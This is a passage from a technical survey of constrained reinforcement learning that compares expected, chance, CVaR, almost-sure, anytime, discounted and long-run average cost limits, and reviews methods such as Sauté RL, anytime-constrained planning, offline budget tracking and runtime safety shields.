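Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average over a given share of the worst outcomes. In the test case, the worst 5% of runs consist of the 1% that cost 100 and another 4% that cost nothing, so their average is 20. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, give a formula that also works when the share cuts through a group of equal outcomes:

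CVaR at level α = the minimum over all numbers ν of ν + E[max(0, X − ν)]/(1 − α).

Here, the minimum is at ν = 0, where the formula gives 1/0.05 = 20.

The result depends on the chosen level. The test case would fail a chance constraint at 99.5% but just pass a CVaR constraint at 90%, since the worst 10% of runs cost 10 on average. CVaR equals the expected total at level 0 and approaches the highest possible total as the level nears 100%. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) describes CVaR as a replacement for the expected cost that accounts for rare, extreme outcomes. If the rare cost in the test case were 900 instead of 100, the expected total would be 9. The test case would still pass the expected-total constraint and the earlier chance constraint, but its CVaR at 95% would rise from 20 to 180.

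Some constraints limit the cost of each step instead of a total, such as a maximum torque for a robot arm. Such a limit does not bound the total, because the robot can incur an acceptable cost at every step forever. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, show that an almost-sure limit on a total of non-negative costs is equivalent to limiting the cost of each step to the remaining budget.

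This equivalence requires each step's limit to depend on what the policy has already spent. Suppose the budget for two steps is 1. A policy may spend 1 unit in either step, but not in both. Fixed limits that allow 1 unit in either step would also allow 1 unit in both, for a total of 2.

The word "anytime" refers to different guarantees in two papers. In *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés, 2025), it means that training can stop at any time and still return, with a prescribed confidence, a policy whose expected total cost is within the limit. The anytime constraint in the table comes from *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan and Zhu, 2024) and restricts the running total at every step of every possible run.

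The term "worst case" can also be misleading, because it may describe a constraint on an expected total. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust Constrained MDP* (Ganguly and Ghosh, 2025) studies policies that must meet such a constraint under the worst transition probabilities in some set, because a simulator may differ from the real environment. If the chance of the rare cost in the test case could be anywhere between 1% and 10%, the worst expected total would be 10, so the policy would still pass.

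### Which constraints imply which

For the same limit d, the constraints on the undiscounted total are related as follows:

- An anytime constraint implies an almost-sure limit on the final total, because the final total is the last of the running totals.
- An almost-sure limit implies a CVaR limit at every level, because no average of numbers up to d can exceed d.
- A CVaR limit at level α implies a limit on the expected total, since the worst runs cost at least as much on average as all runs together.
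- A CVaR limit at level α also implies a chance constraint at level α. If more than 5% of runs exceeded d, for example, the average over the worst 5% would exceed it too.

A policy can keep its expected cost within a limit and still violate a chance constraint, or the reverse. Suppose the limit is 10, and the chance constraint requires the cost to stay within that limit with probability at least 95%. A policy with a cost of 12 with probability 0.8, and otherwise 0, has an expected cost of 9.6 but exceeds the limit in 80% of runs. A policy with a cost of 100,000 with probability 0.01, and otherwise 0, satisfies the chance constraint, although its expected cost is 1,000.

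If no cost is negative, a lower limit on the expected total can guarantee a chance constraint. By Markov's inequality, the probability that the total X exceeds d is at most E[X]/d, so limiting the expected total to 0.5 keeps the total within 10 with probability at least 95%. This limit is stricter than necessary for the test case, which it rules out because the expected total is 1, even though the total exceeds 10 in only 1% of runs. No positive limit on the expected total guarantees an almost-sure limit, because a cost large enough to break the almost-sure limit can be rare enough to keep the expected total within its own limit.

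If no cost is negative, a finite expected total still guarantees a weaker kind of boundedness. Almost every run has a finite total and so stays within some limit, but there may be no single limit that works for all runs, as with the robot that searches for its dock.

Chance constraints often concern unsafe states rather than an accumulated total. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) give the example of limiting the probability that a robot hits an obstacle during an episode. They point out that limiting an expected cost can guarantee such a constraint if the cost is chosen suitably, but that the two kinds of constraint are not equivalent.

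One suitable cost is 1 for every step in an unsafe state. The expected total is then the expected number of unsafe steps, which is at least the probability of entering an unsafe state. Wachi and colleagues call a limit on this total a conservative approximation, since it can exclude policies that the chance constraint allows. For example, if a robot enters an unsafe area with probability 0.1% and then needs 50 steps to leave, its expected total is 0.05. This exceeds a limit of 0.01, even though the probability of entering is well below 1%. If only the first entry has a cost, the expected total equals the probability of entering, but the state must then record whether the robot has already entered an unsafe area.

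### When the final total is enough

Negative costs can make an anytime constraint stricter than a limit on the final total. McMahan and Zhu use negative costs to model refuelling at petrol stations. Suppose a car has a 10-unit tank and needs 15 units to reach a station that provides 8. The final total would be 7, which is within the limit of 10, but the car runs out of fuel before it reaches the station.

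If no cost is negative, the running total cannot fall, so a limit on the final total is equivalent to the same limit at every step. Sootla and colleagues rely on this when they replace the first constraint with the second.

McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, calculates the cost of a deterministic policy for a run with a fixed number of steps by working backwards from the end. Let K(s) be the cost from state s onwards, c the cost of the policy's action in s, and K(t) the cost from each possible next state t:

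| Constraint | Cost from state s |
|---|---|
| Expected total | K(s) = c + the average of K(t), weighted by probability |
| Almost-sure total | K(s) = c + the largest K(t) |
| Anytime | K(s) = c + the larger of 0 and the largest K(t) |

Only the first formula uses the values of the probabilities. The other two depend only on which next states are possible, like the guarantees in the previous sections. The 0 in the last formula stops later negative costs from making up for an earlier breach of the limit. If no cost is negative, K(t) is never below 0, so the last two formulas give the same result.

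An anytime constraint is an energy objective with the signs reversed and the limit d as the starting credit. Two-sided limits on a running total are equivalent to two anytime constraints, one on the total and one on its negative.

### A discounted total hides later costs

Discounting gives a finite number even when the true total grows forever. If every step costs 1 and γ = 0.99, the discounted total is

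1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100.

A policy with this cost satisfies any discounted limit of 100 or more, although its running total eventually exceeds every limit. It still satisfies the discounted limit if that limit must hold almost surely, since the discounted total is exactly 100 on every run. The almost-sure constraint of Sootla and colleagues uses a discounted total over an infinite run, so this policy would satisfy it too. In practice, they train on runs of finite length.

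We can interpret the discounted total as the expected total cost of an imaginary process that ends with probability 1 − γ after each step. This is consistent with Altman (1998), *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, where discounted cost is a special case of total cost. With γ = 0.99, the imaginary process lasts 100 steps on average, though the real one may run for years.

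The discounted total is also a weighted average of the running totals:

c₁ + γc₂ + γ²c₃ + … = (1 − γ) · (W(1) + γW(2) + γ²W(3) + …).

The weights on the right add up to 1, so if the running total always stays between L and U, the discounted total does too, even if some costs are negative. The converse fails because the weights shrink towards 0, so later running totals can grow past U without pushing the discounted total above it.

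A policy can meet a limit on discounted cost by postponing harm. With a discount factor of 0.99, a failure that is certain to happen after 500 steps, at a cost of 1, adds only 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.0066, to the total. If the total is treated as the probability of failure, this policy satisfies a limit of 1% even though it always fails. Even a cost of one million adds less than 1 to the total if it comes after 1,375 steps.

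The effect is much smaller in short runs. With γ = 0.99 and no negative costs, the true total over 100 steps is at most 2.7 times the discounted total. A designer can therefore guarantee the limit on the true total by setting a lower limit on the discounted total.

### An average allows unlimited swings

A long-run average constraint suits tasks that go on indefinitely. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (Yu, Bae and Lee, 2026) gives the example of a wireless transmitter that must use as little power as possible while keeping its average delay within a limit. Such a constraint sets an allowance per step, so how it compares with boundedness depends on how far the total can rise above the accumulated allowance.

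Suppose the allowance is 1 per step, and a fair coin decides whether each step costs 0 or 2. The average cost is 1, so the constraint holds. But the excess W(n) − n rises or falls by 1 at each step, and it almost surely passes every upper and lower limit, as in any gambling component. Its standard deviation after n steps is √n, or 100 after 10,000 steps.

An average strictly below the allowance does not prevent large breaches either. If the chance of a cost of 2 is 49%, the average is 0.98, but the probability that the excess ever reaches +10 is (0.49/0.51)¹⁰, or about 67%.

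Any finite cost, even a billion units from a single accident, also adds nothing to a long-run average, because the number of steps grows without limit. McMahan and Zhu observe that every policy in their setting, where runs have a fixed length, would have a long-run average cost of 0. Methods for average constraints therefore cannot enforce an anytime limit.

Discounted and average constraints can disagree in either direction, as two simple cost sequences show for γ = 0.99:

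| Cost sequence | Discounted total | Long-run average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 for 500 steps, then 1 forever | 0.66 | 1 |
| 1 for 500 steps, then 0 forever | 99.3 | 0 |

Yu and colleagues warn that limiting the discounted cost does not necessarily keep the average cost within the corresponding limit. Their algorithm learns under a constraint on the average cost. With high probability, its total violation of this constraint over T steps of learning is at most proportional to √T, up to logarithmic factors. The violation per step therefore tends to 0, but the bound on the total grows with T.

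### What certainty costs

The main objection to almost-sure limits is that they can rule out useful policies, or even every policy. The robot that searches for its dock cannot meet any such limit, and the courier with the unreliable detour has to give up the track, although the track has a lower average penalty. Wachi and colleagues conclude that constraints that must hold with probability one usually provide more safety but less reward, and that the choice of constraint should depend on how much safety the application needs.

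Lowering an almost-sure limit even slightly can also reduce the best achievable reward to 0. Suppose a policy has one opportunity to take an action with a cost of 10 and a reward of 100. Under an almost-sure limit of 10, it can take the action and earn 100. Under an almost-sure limit of 9.9, it can never take the action, so it earns 0. McMahan and Zhu use a similar example. If the limit of 9.9 applies only to the expected cost, the policy can take the action with probability 0.99 and earn 99 on average.

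But an almost-sure limit does not always reduce the reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) compares two policies for an MDP in which going left causes 1 unit of damage and earns 1 unit of reward, while going right ends the run. With an almost-sure damage limit of 5, the best policy goes left five times and then right. With a limit of 5 on expected damage, the paper's optimal policy goes left with probability 5/6 each time. Both policies earn 5 on average, but the random policy exceeds 5 units of damage in about 33% of runs and causes at least 20 units in about 2.6%.

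The policy that counts to five also satisfies the expected constraint, so that constraint gives no reason to prefer either policy. An algorithm whose policies depend only on the current state can find the random policy but not the one that counts.

Lowering the expected limit is not a reliable way to prevent breaches. In an example from McMahan and Zhu, with numbers added here, a first job costs 0 or 10 with equal probability, and a policy may then take a second job that costs 10 and earns 100. The total cost must not exceed 10. A policy that takes the second job only if the first was free always stays within the limit and earns 50 on average. If only the expected total must stay within 10, a policy can also earn 50 on average by tossing a coin to decide whether to take the second job, but its total cost is 20 in a quarter of runs. Lowering the expected limit to 5 prevents this, but only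 by ruling out the second job, so the policy earns nothing.

Chance constraints also fail to discourage further costs once a run has exceeded its limit, because those costs do not affect the constraint. If an unavoidable first cost exceeds the limit in 5% of runs, a policy can satisfy a 95% chance constraint while taking any action that increases reward in those runs, whatever the additional cost.

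Stricter constraints can also require more computation. For a single anytime constraint, McMahan's backward calculation finds a policy with the lowest cost in polynomial time, which shows whether any policy can stay within the limit. Finding the policy with the highest reward is NP-hard, even with one state and two actions, because even this case includes the knapsack problem of choosing the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. With two anytime constraints, just finding a policy that satisfies both is NP-hard.

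## How do learning methods enforce a cumulative limit with probability one?

Almost-sure and anytime limits restrict every possible run, so a policy usually has to depend on how much of the budget the current run has already used. Most learning methods for such limits therefore add the remaining budget to the state.

### Adding the budget to the state

Learning methods can pair each state with the remaining budget b. An action with cost c changes b to b − c. This is the same as the earlier pairing of states with running totals, except that only one limit matters. A policy that depends only on the current pair can choose different actions in the same state depending on how much of the budget has been used, and a learning algorithm can treat b as an additional observation.

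Without this number, a policy may have to give up reward. In the earlier left-right example from *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, a policy that counts its steps to the left can earn 5 within a damage limit of 5. A policy that depends only on the state and goes left with probability p exceeds the limit with probability p⁶. This is positive unless p = 0, so the policy has to go right at once and earns nothing.

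*Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) describes a robot with two routes through a hazardous area, where each unit of time has a cost. The routes cross in the middle. Suppose the first has a cost of 6 before the crossing and 2 after it, the second has a cost of 2 before and 6 after, and the limit is 8. Both routes stay within the limit, but switching from the first to the second at the crossing brings the total to 12. If the higher-cost second half is faster, a policy that ignores accumulated cost must either never use it or risk exceeding the limit.

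The remaining budget is also the only information about the past that a policy needs. To prove this, *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* assigns a penalty of 1 to each damaging step beyond the budget and 0 to every other step. A policy stays within the budget with probability one exactly when its expected total penalty is 0. This turns the almost-sure limit into a limit on an expected total, for which Altman's theory provides an optimal policy that depends only on the current state and remaining budget.

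McMahan and Zhu add that the policy never needs to randomise. If a randomised policy stays within an anytime limit, every action it might choose does too, so a deterministic policy can take the one with the highest expected reward.

### Learning the smallest safe budget

*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* assumes a finite MDP in which each step causes either 0 or 1 unit of damage and every policy eventually reaches a final state. For each state s and action a, the method computes k(s,a), the smallest budget with which a policy can take a in s and be certain of staying within the limit:

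k(s,a) = max over possible next states t of [damage(s,a,t) + min over actions a′ of k(t,a′)].

Here, damage(s,a,t) is 1 if the transition can cause damage and 0 otherwise. The equation is the least-budget equation for a single limit, with a separate number for each action. The same iteration from 0 finds its smallest solution.

A policy then stays within the limit exactly when it never takes an action whose k(s,a) exceeds the remaining budget. A learning method can search for a high reward among only these policies, which also makes the search smaller.

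To learn these budgets, it is enough to discover which transitions are possible. The learner can sample each state-action pair N times in a simulator and record every outcome it sees. Suppose that every possible outcome has a probability of at least μ. With |S| states and |A| actions, the learner finds all outcomes with probability at least 1 − δ if

N ≥ (1/μ) · ln(2|S|²|A|/δ).

To see why, consider an outcome with probability at least μ. All N samples miss it with probability at most (1 − μ)^N, which is at most e^(−μN). There are at most 2|S|²|A| combinations of a state, an action, a next state and a damage value, so the probability of missing at least one possible combination is at most 2|S|²|A| · e^(−μN), which is at most δ for the given N.

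For 50 states, two actions, μ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 1,221 samples per pair, or 122,100 in all. Ignoring logarithmic factors, learning the budgets takes on the order of 1/μ samples per pair, which is 100 here. Learning a policy whose discounted reward is within ε of the best possible takes on the order of 1/((1 − γ)³ε²) samples per pair, which is 100 million for γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1.

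This calculation assumes that the learner can try any action in any state any number of times. Doing this is harmless in a simulator, but on a real machine it would cause the damage that the limit is supposed to prevent.

Tracking the budget can make rewards steadier as well as limit damage. In a variant of the left-right example, going left causes damage only 60% of the time. A policy that goes left until it has caused 5 units of damage earns 8.3 on average and never less than 5. The paper's optimal policy for an expected damage of 5 earns the same average reward, but it earns less than 5 in about 43% of runs.

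### Penalising an empty budget

Sauté RL, the method of Sootla and colleagues, also works with continuous states and with costs of any non-negative size. It tracks the remaining budget z, which starts at the limit d and changes after each step with cost c:

z′ = (z − c)/γ.

Dividing by the discount factor γ accounts for the lower weight of later costs. For example, with d = 10 and γ = 0.99, a first step without cost raises z from 10 to about 10.1, because the same allowance covers slightly more cost from the second step on. If γ = 1, as in all the experiments in the Sauté RL paper, z falls by the cost of each step.

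The method then replaces the task cost that the policy minimises, such as the distance from a target position, with a fixed penalty n whenever z is negative. Since safety costs are never negative, z stays negative once it falls below zero, and the run incurs the penalty at every later step. These changes affect only the environment, so they work with almost any existing learning algorithm.

Sootla and colleagues prove three results under mild continuity assumptions:

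- For every finite n, some optimal policy depends only on the state and z.
- As n grows, the lowest achievable cost rises towards the lowest cost with an infinite penalty.
- If the problem with an infinite penalty has an optimal policy of finite cost, this policy is also optimal under the almost-sure limit.

The almost-sure guarantee therefore requires an infinite penalty, but training uses a finite one. Suppose a shortcut saves 2 units of task cost and breaks the limit with probability 1/10,000. If the penalties after a breach add up to 10,000, the expected penalty is only 1 unit, so the optimal policy takes the shortcut. A larger penalty would prevent this, but very large penalties interfere with training. In a double-pendulum balancing task, raising the penalty n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of runs with unusually high safety costs, but values of 10,000 and 100,000 increased that number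 again. Sootla and colleagues suspect numerical problems, since the task cost per step lies between 0 and 1.

"Sauté RL: Almost Surely Safe Reinforcement Learning Using State Augmentation" trained policies with five random seeds and tested most of them on 100 runs. When Sauté RL was combined with three standard algorithms to swing up a single pendulum with a budget of 30, all test runs stayed within the budget. With methods that limit the expected cost, some runs exceeded it. The results were similar for a double pendulum with a budget of 40 and a robot arm with a budget of 10. In Safety Gym, a harder set of simulated navigation tasks, a few runs exceeded the limit even with Sauté RL.

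Sootla and colleagues describe the pendulum policies as safe with probability one, but test runs cannot establish this. A policy that breaks the limit in 3% of runs still has about a 5% chance of passing 100 tests.

In the experiments, removing the budget variable made the double-pendulum policy leave much of its budget unused and perform the task much worse. Removing it did little harm in the swing-up task, because all test runs began near the same position and had used similar amounts of the budget at any given time. An evaluation with similar starting positions can therefore fail to show that the variable is needed.

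Because the budget is part of the state, one policy can work for several budgets. Policies trained only with a budget of 60 performed about as well at budgets of 40 and 80 as policies trained for those budgets, though they sometimes exceeded the budget. Choosing a random budget between 5 and 100 for each training run worked better.

Sootla and colleagues acknowledge that Sauté RL does not prevent breaches during training. A policy can learn from the penalty only after some training run has incurred it. Their follow-up method, Simmer, starts with a strict budget and gradually raises it towards the real one. One version adjusts the budget according to the gap between the planned and observed cost, while another learns when to raise or lower it. This can reduce the number of breaches, but Sootla and colleagues consider it nearly impossible to avoid them entirely without a model of the environment,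 since the learner almost certainly has to visit unsafe regions to locate them.

### When costs can be negative

The anytime constraints of McMahan and Zhu also allow negative costs. For runs with a fixed number of steps H, their method constructs only the pairs of a state and a total that a run can reach without breaking the limit:

1. Start with the initial state and a total of 0.
2. In each pair, allow an action only if none of its possible costs takes the total above the limit.
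3. Add every pair to which an allowed action can lead, and repeat until step H.
4. Find the best policy for the resulting MDP by working backwards from the last step.

An action that is safe now may still lead to a pair with no allowed action. Working backwards prevents this by giving such a pair a value of minus infinity, which rules out any action that might lead to it.

The running time is proportional to the number of different totals that can occur at a given step. If all costs are whole numbers from 0 to 10, at most 10H + 1 totals are possible after H steps. If the policy can instead choose at each step whether to add the next cost in the sequence 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, 2^H totals are possible. McMahan and Zhu show that the method takes polynomial time when the number of digits needed to write the costs grows at most logarithmically with the size of the model.

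No polynomial-time method is likely to work for all costs, because the knapsack problem is a special case. At step i, the policy either takes item i, which adds the item's value to the reward and its weight to the cost, or skips it at no cost. The cost budget is the knapsack's weight limit.

Even finding a policy that respects two constraints is hard. Suppose, for example, that the numbers 3, 4, 5 and 6 come up in turn, and the policy must add each to one of two totals. If neither total may exceed 9, the policy has to divide the numbers into two groups with equal sums, with 3 and 6 in one group and 4 and 5 in the other. Deciding whether a long list of numbers can be divided this way is an NP-complete problem.

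McMahan and Zhu therefore allow the policy to exceed the budget slightly. They round each cost down to a multiple of a small unit ℓ, which reduces the number of different totals. The recorded total falls short of the true one by at most ℓ per step, or Hℓ over H steps. With ℓ = ε/H, the policy earns at least as much as the best policy within the budget and never exceeds the budget by more than ε. For 100 steps with costs between 0 and 1 and ε = 1, there are at most 10,002 recorded totals, compared with up to 2^100 exact ones.

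This scheme takes polynomial time for a fixed number of constraints if the largest single cost is at most polynomial in the size of the model. A second version, which allows an excess proportional to the budget, also takes polynomial time if the largest cost is at most a polynomial multiple of the budget. This second condition is easy to meet when no cost is negative, because an action that costs more than the budget is never allowed. A condition like this is necessary when costs can be negative, because a knapsack problem with negative weights remains NP-hard even if the policy may exceed the budget by ε.

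If the budget must never be exceeded, a designer can run the same algorithm with a budget of B − ε. The policy then earns at least the best reward possible under this smaller budget, but that can be much less than the best reward under B. In the earlier example with a single opportunity to use 10 units of the budget for a reward of 100, the best reward drops to 0 if the budget is below 10.

In tests on random knapsack problems, the strict and relaxed versions earned nearly the same reward. The exact method took about a minute for 15 steps, while the relaxed version took at most 2 seconds for 100 steps. The timing test used a budget of 100 to produce as many different totals as possible. Since each item weighed at most 1, no policy could have exceeded this budget, so the test measures only speed.

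A learner that does not know the transition probabilities can apply an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm to the same pairs. McMahan and Zhu left open how the learner could find a policy that stays within the limits without breaking them while it learns.

### Learning from recorded data

A learner can avoid harm during training by using only existing data. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (Brahmanage and Kumar, 2026) applies this approach to ships in the Singapore Strait, where trial and error would be unacceptable but records of past voyages are plentiful.

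Their method first ignores the reward and estimates Q(s,a), the lowest expected future cost after taking action a in state s. It then learns a policy that takes a only if Q(s,a) is at most the remaining budget b. If nothing is random, the budget follows the same rule as in Sauté RL, and the limit holds exactly. When outcomes are random, the method uses a different rule:

b′ = V(t) + (b − Q(s,a))/γ.

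Here, V(t) is the lowest expected future cost from the next state t. The new budget is V(t) plus whatever budget the policy had beyond the expected need, so an unlucky outcome can raise the budget.

In the earlier courier example, the track costs 1 but has a 10% chance of requiring a detour that costs another 3. Ignoring discounting, the expected cost is 1.3, so a budget of 1.3 is enough to take the track. If the courier needs the detour, the rule sets the budget to 3. The trip then costs 4, more than three times the original budget, although the average is still 1.3. Brahmanage and Kumar prove only that the expected total stays within the limit, so their method does not enforce an almost-sure limit when outcomes are random.

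They tested it on 38 benchmark tasks and divided each cost by its limit, so that 1 is the highest acceptable average. The method's average cost was 0.57 on 21 Safety Gym tasks, 0.67 on 8 tasks with other simulated robots and 0.81 on 9 driving tasks. Of the four methods in the main comparison, only one also kept its average below 1 in all three groups, and it earned a much lower reward on the driving tasks (0.38 compared with 0.69). But the costs varied widely. On one navigation task, they averaged 0.79 with a standard deviation of 2.10, so some results must have been far above 1.

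In the ship task, the policy completed 88% of voyages, compared with 73% for the best alternative. It came too close to other ships at a rate of 0.26, slightly below the 0.30 in the recorded voyages. One alternative had a lower rate of 0.11 but never completed a voyage.

### Tracking violations during learning

To achieve the previous section's √T bound on total violations, the algorithm of Yu and colleagues records the excess so far, z, as part of the state. Each step can raise or lower z by up to 1, so a later surplus can make up for an earlier violation.

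Sauté RL's penalty for a negative budget would be too severe here, since an excess may be temporary. Yu and colleagues instead use a penalty function Φ(z) that is 0 if there is no excess, grows slowly for a small excess and at a constant rate for a large one. In each step, they add Φ(z) − Φ(z′) to the reward, where z′ is the excess after the step. Over a whole run, these terms cancel except for the penalty for the final excess, so a violation that is later offset has no lasting effect on the total reward.

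The algorithm assumes that the rewards and constraint values are known, so it has to learn only the transition probabilities. It also needs to know the margin by which some policy can satisfy the constraint. In a test with 32,000 steps and ten repetitions, its total excess grew sublinearly with time, while two earlier algorithms accumulated violations at a constant rate.

A bound of order √T does not distinguish a total that stays within limits from one that fluctuates at random. If each head adds 1 and each tail subtracts 1, the total after T tosses of a fair coin is also typically about √T away from 0.

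### Checking each action before it happens

Another approach leaves the learned policy unchanged and adds a shield, a program that checks each action and replaces it if it is unsafe. The Constraint Projection Safety Shield of Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, divides the remaining budget by the number of remaining steps to get the highest cost allowed in the next step. It lowers this limit if traffic is dense or changing quickly, and it replaces any action that exceeds the limit with a safer one.

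This rule keeps the total penalty within the budget if the penalties are known exactly and an action with a small enough penalty is always available. With m steps left and a remaining budget of R, the next step's penalty is at most R/m, so the remaining budget cannot become negative.

The second condition is strong. A zero-cost action may lead to a state where every action costs 5, and the shield would allow that action because it checks only the cost of the next step. The smallest safe budgets k(s,a) avoid this problem because they include the worst-case later costs.

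Dividing the budget equally can also be too strict. Suppose a policy has a budget of 10 for 100 steps, and each action costs 0 or 1. The allowance begins at 0.1 per step and, if the policy incurs no cost, reaches 1 only when ten steps are left. The policy therefore cannot take any action that costs 1 during the first 90 steps.

Tomashevskiy tested the shield in four simulated driving tasks with different levels of traffic. The shield reduced the average collision rate by about 92%, from 0.0822 to 0.0069. The remaining collisions do not contradict the guarantee. In the merging task, for example, the cost measures how close the car comes to other vehicles, and limiting that cost does not rule out collisions. These results compare the shielded policy with the same policy without a shield, so they do not show how much better the changing allowance is than a fixed one.

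*Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) evaluates another shield at many budgets, using the average cost per episode. The shield kept this average within most of the budgets, and the violations occurred mainly at budgets close to zero.

Similar methods can teach language-model agents to limit the resources they use. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (Lamb, Golinski and colleagues, 2026) trains agents with budgets for generated text, calls to other programs, or steps. The prompt states the remaining budget at every turn. The paper compares ten ways of including the budget in training, and a fixed reward of −1 for exceeding the budget generally led to the fewest overruns. But no method kept the agents within every budget, since a penalty discourages overruns without preventing them. A separate program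 can enforce the limit by stopping the agent when the budget runs out, though this may leave the task unfinished.

### What finite data cannot rule out

Almost-sure limits at every step depend only on which transitions are possible. They are therefore easier to learn if every possible transition has a known minimum probability μ, and impossible to learn with any confidence if no such minimum is known.

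If the courier's detour fails with probability one in a million, and each new attempt adds another 3 to the total, no finite budget is certain to be enough. If the detour never fails, a budget of 3 is enough. After 10,000 detours, there is a 99% chance that the courier has seen no failure, in which case the data are the same as if the detour never fails. More data would not solve this, because the probability of failure could be smaller still.

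A limit on the expected cost is much less sensitive to rare failures. The possibility of failure raises the expected cost of getting home from 3 to about 3.000003, so a learner that overlooks it still estimates the expected cost almost correctly.

Errors in learned budgets are also unsafe, because they can only make a budget too low. The learner takes the maximum over the outcomes it has sampled, and sampling can miss possible transitions but never produces impossible ones.

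Without a known μ, samples can still show that any overlooked outcome is probably rare. With 50 states, two actions and 10,000 samples per state-action pair, the earlier formula implies with 95% confidence that each unseen outcome has less than about a 0.12% chance of occurring each time the policy takes the action. But over 1,000 repetitions of the action, the chance that such an outcome occurs at least once can reach about 70%, and if the policy repeats the action forever, the outcome occurs almost surely.

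Continuous states make the problem worse. Sootla and colleagues give Gaussian transition noise as an example that satisfies their assumptions. Such noise can move the process any distance in a single step, although large jumps are extremely unlikely. Every unsafe region may then be reachable at every step, so a strict almost-sure limit may be impossible to satisfy. In that case, a policy that passes every test only keeps the probability of a breach low.

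### What the analysis of end components adds

Most of the learning methods avoid signed costs over an infinite run:

| Method | Costs | Length of run | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* | 0 or 1 | ends eventually | fixed limit, almost surely |
| Sootla and colleagues (Sauté RL) | not negative | discounted, or fixed in practice | fixed limit, almost surely, with an infinite penalty |
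| McMahan and Zhu | any sign | fixed or discounted | fixed limit at every step |
| Brahmanage and Kumar | not negative | discounted | limit on the expected total |
| Tomashevskiy | not negative | fixed | fixed limit, if a cheap enough action always exists |
| Yu and colleagues | any sign | no fixed end | excess of order √T, with high probability |

A method for runs of fixed length can give a misleading answer for a process that continues indefinitely. Suppose a gambler must bet 1 unit on a fair coin every round. A budget of H units is certain to last H rounds, so every finite version of the problem has a solution, but no finite budget is enough forever. If the gambler can also rest, a budget of 0 is enough for any number of rounds. The difference is due to the zero end component in which the gambler rests, which a method can find without solving the problem for longer and longer runs.

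The sampling argument for the smallest safe budgets does not depend on the signs of the costs. Once a learner has found all possible transitions of a finite MDP and their costs, it can use the methods from the earlier sections for signed weights with one or two limits. None of the learning methods in the table does this.

If each run may have its own limits, whether those limits exist can also depend on exact probabilities. With the earlier coin, which has a 0.501 chance of adding 1, the total has a lower limit in almost every run, while with a fair coin it has one in almost no run. Distinguishing the two coins with reasonable confidence takes about a million tosses, and no number of tosses can show that a coin is exactly fair. However, if μ is known, a learner can identify a zero end component with high confidence and keep the total bounded there without estimating any probability precisely.
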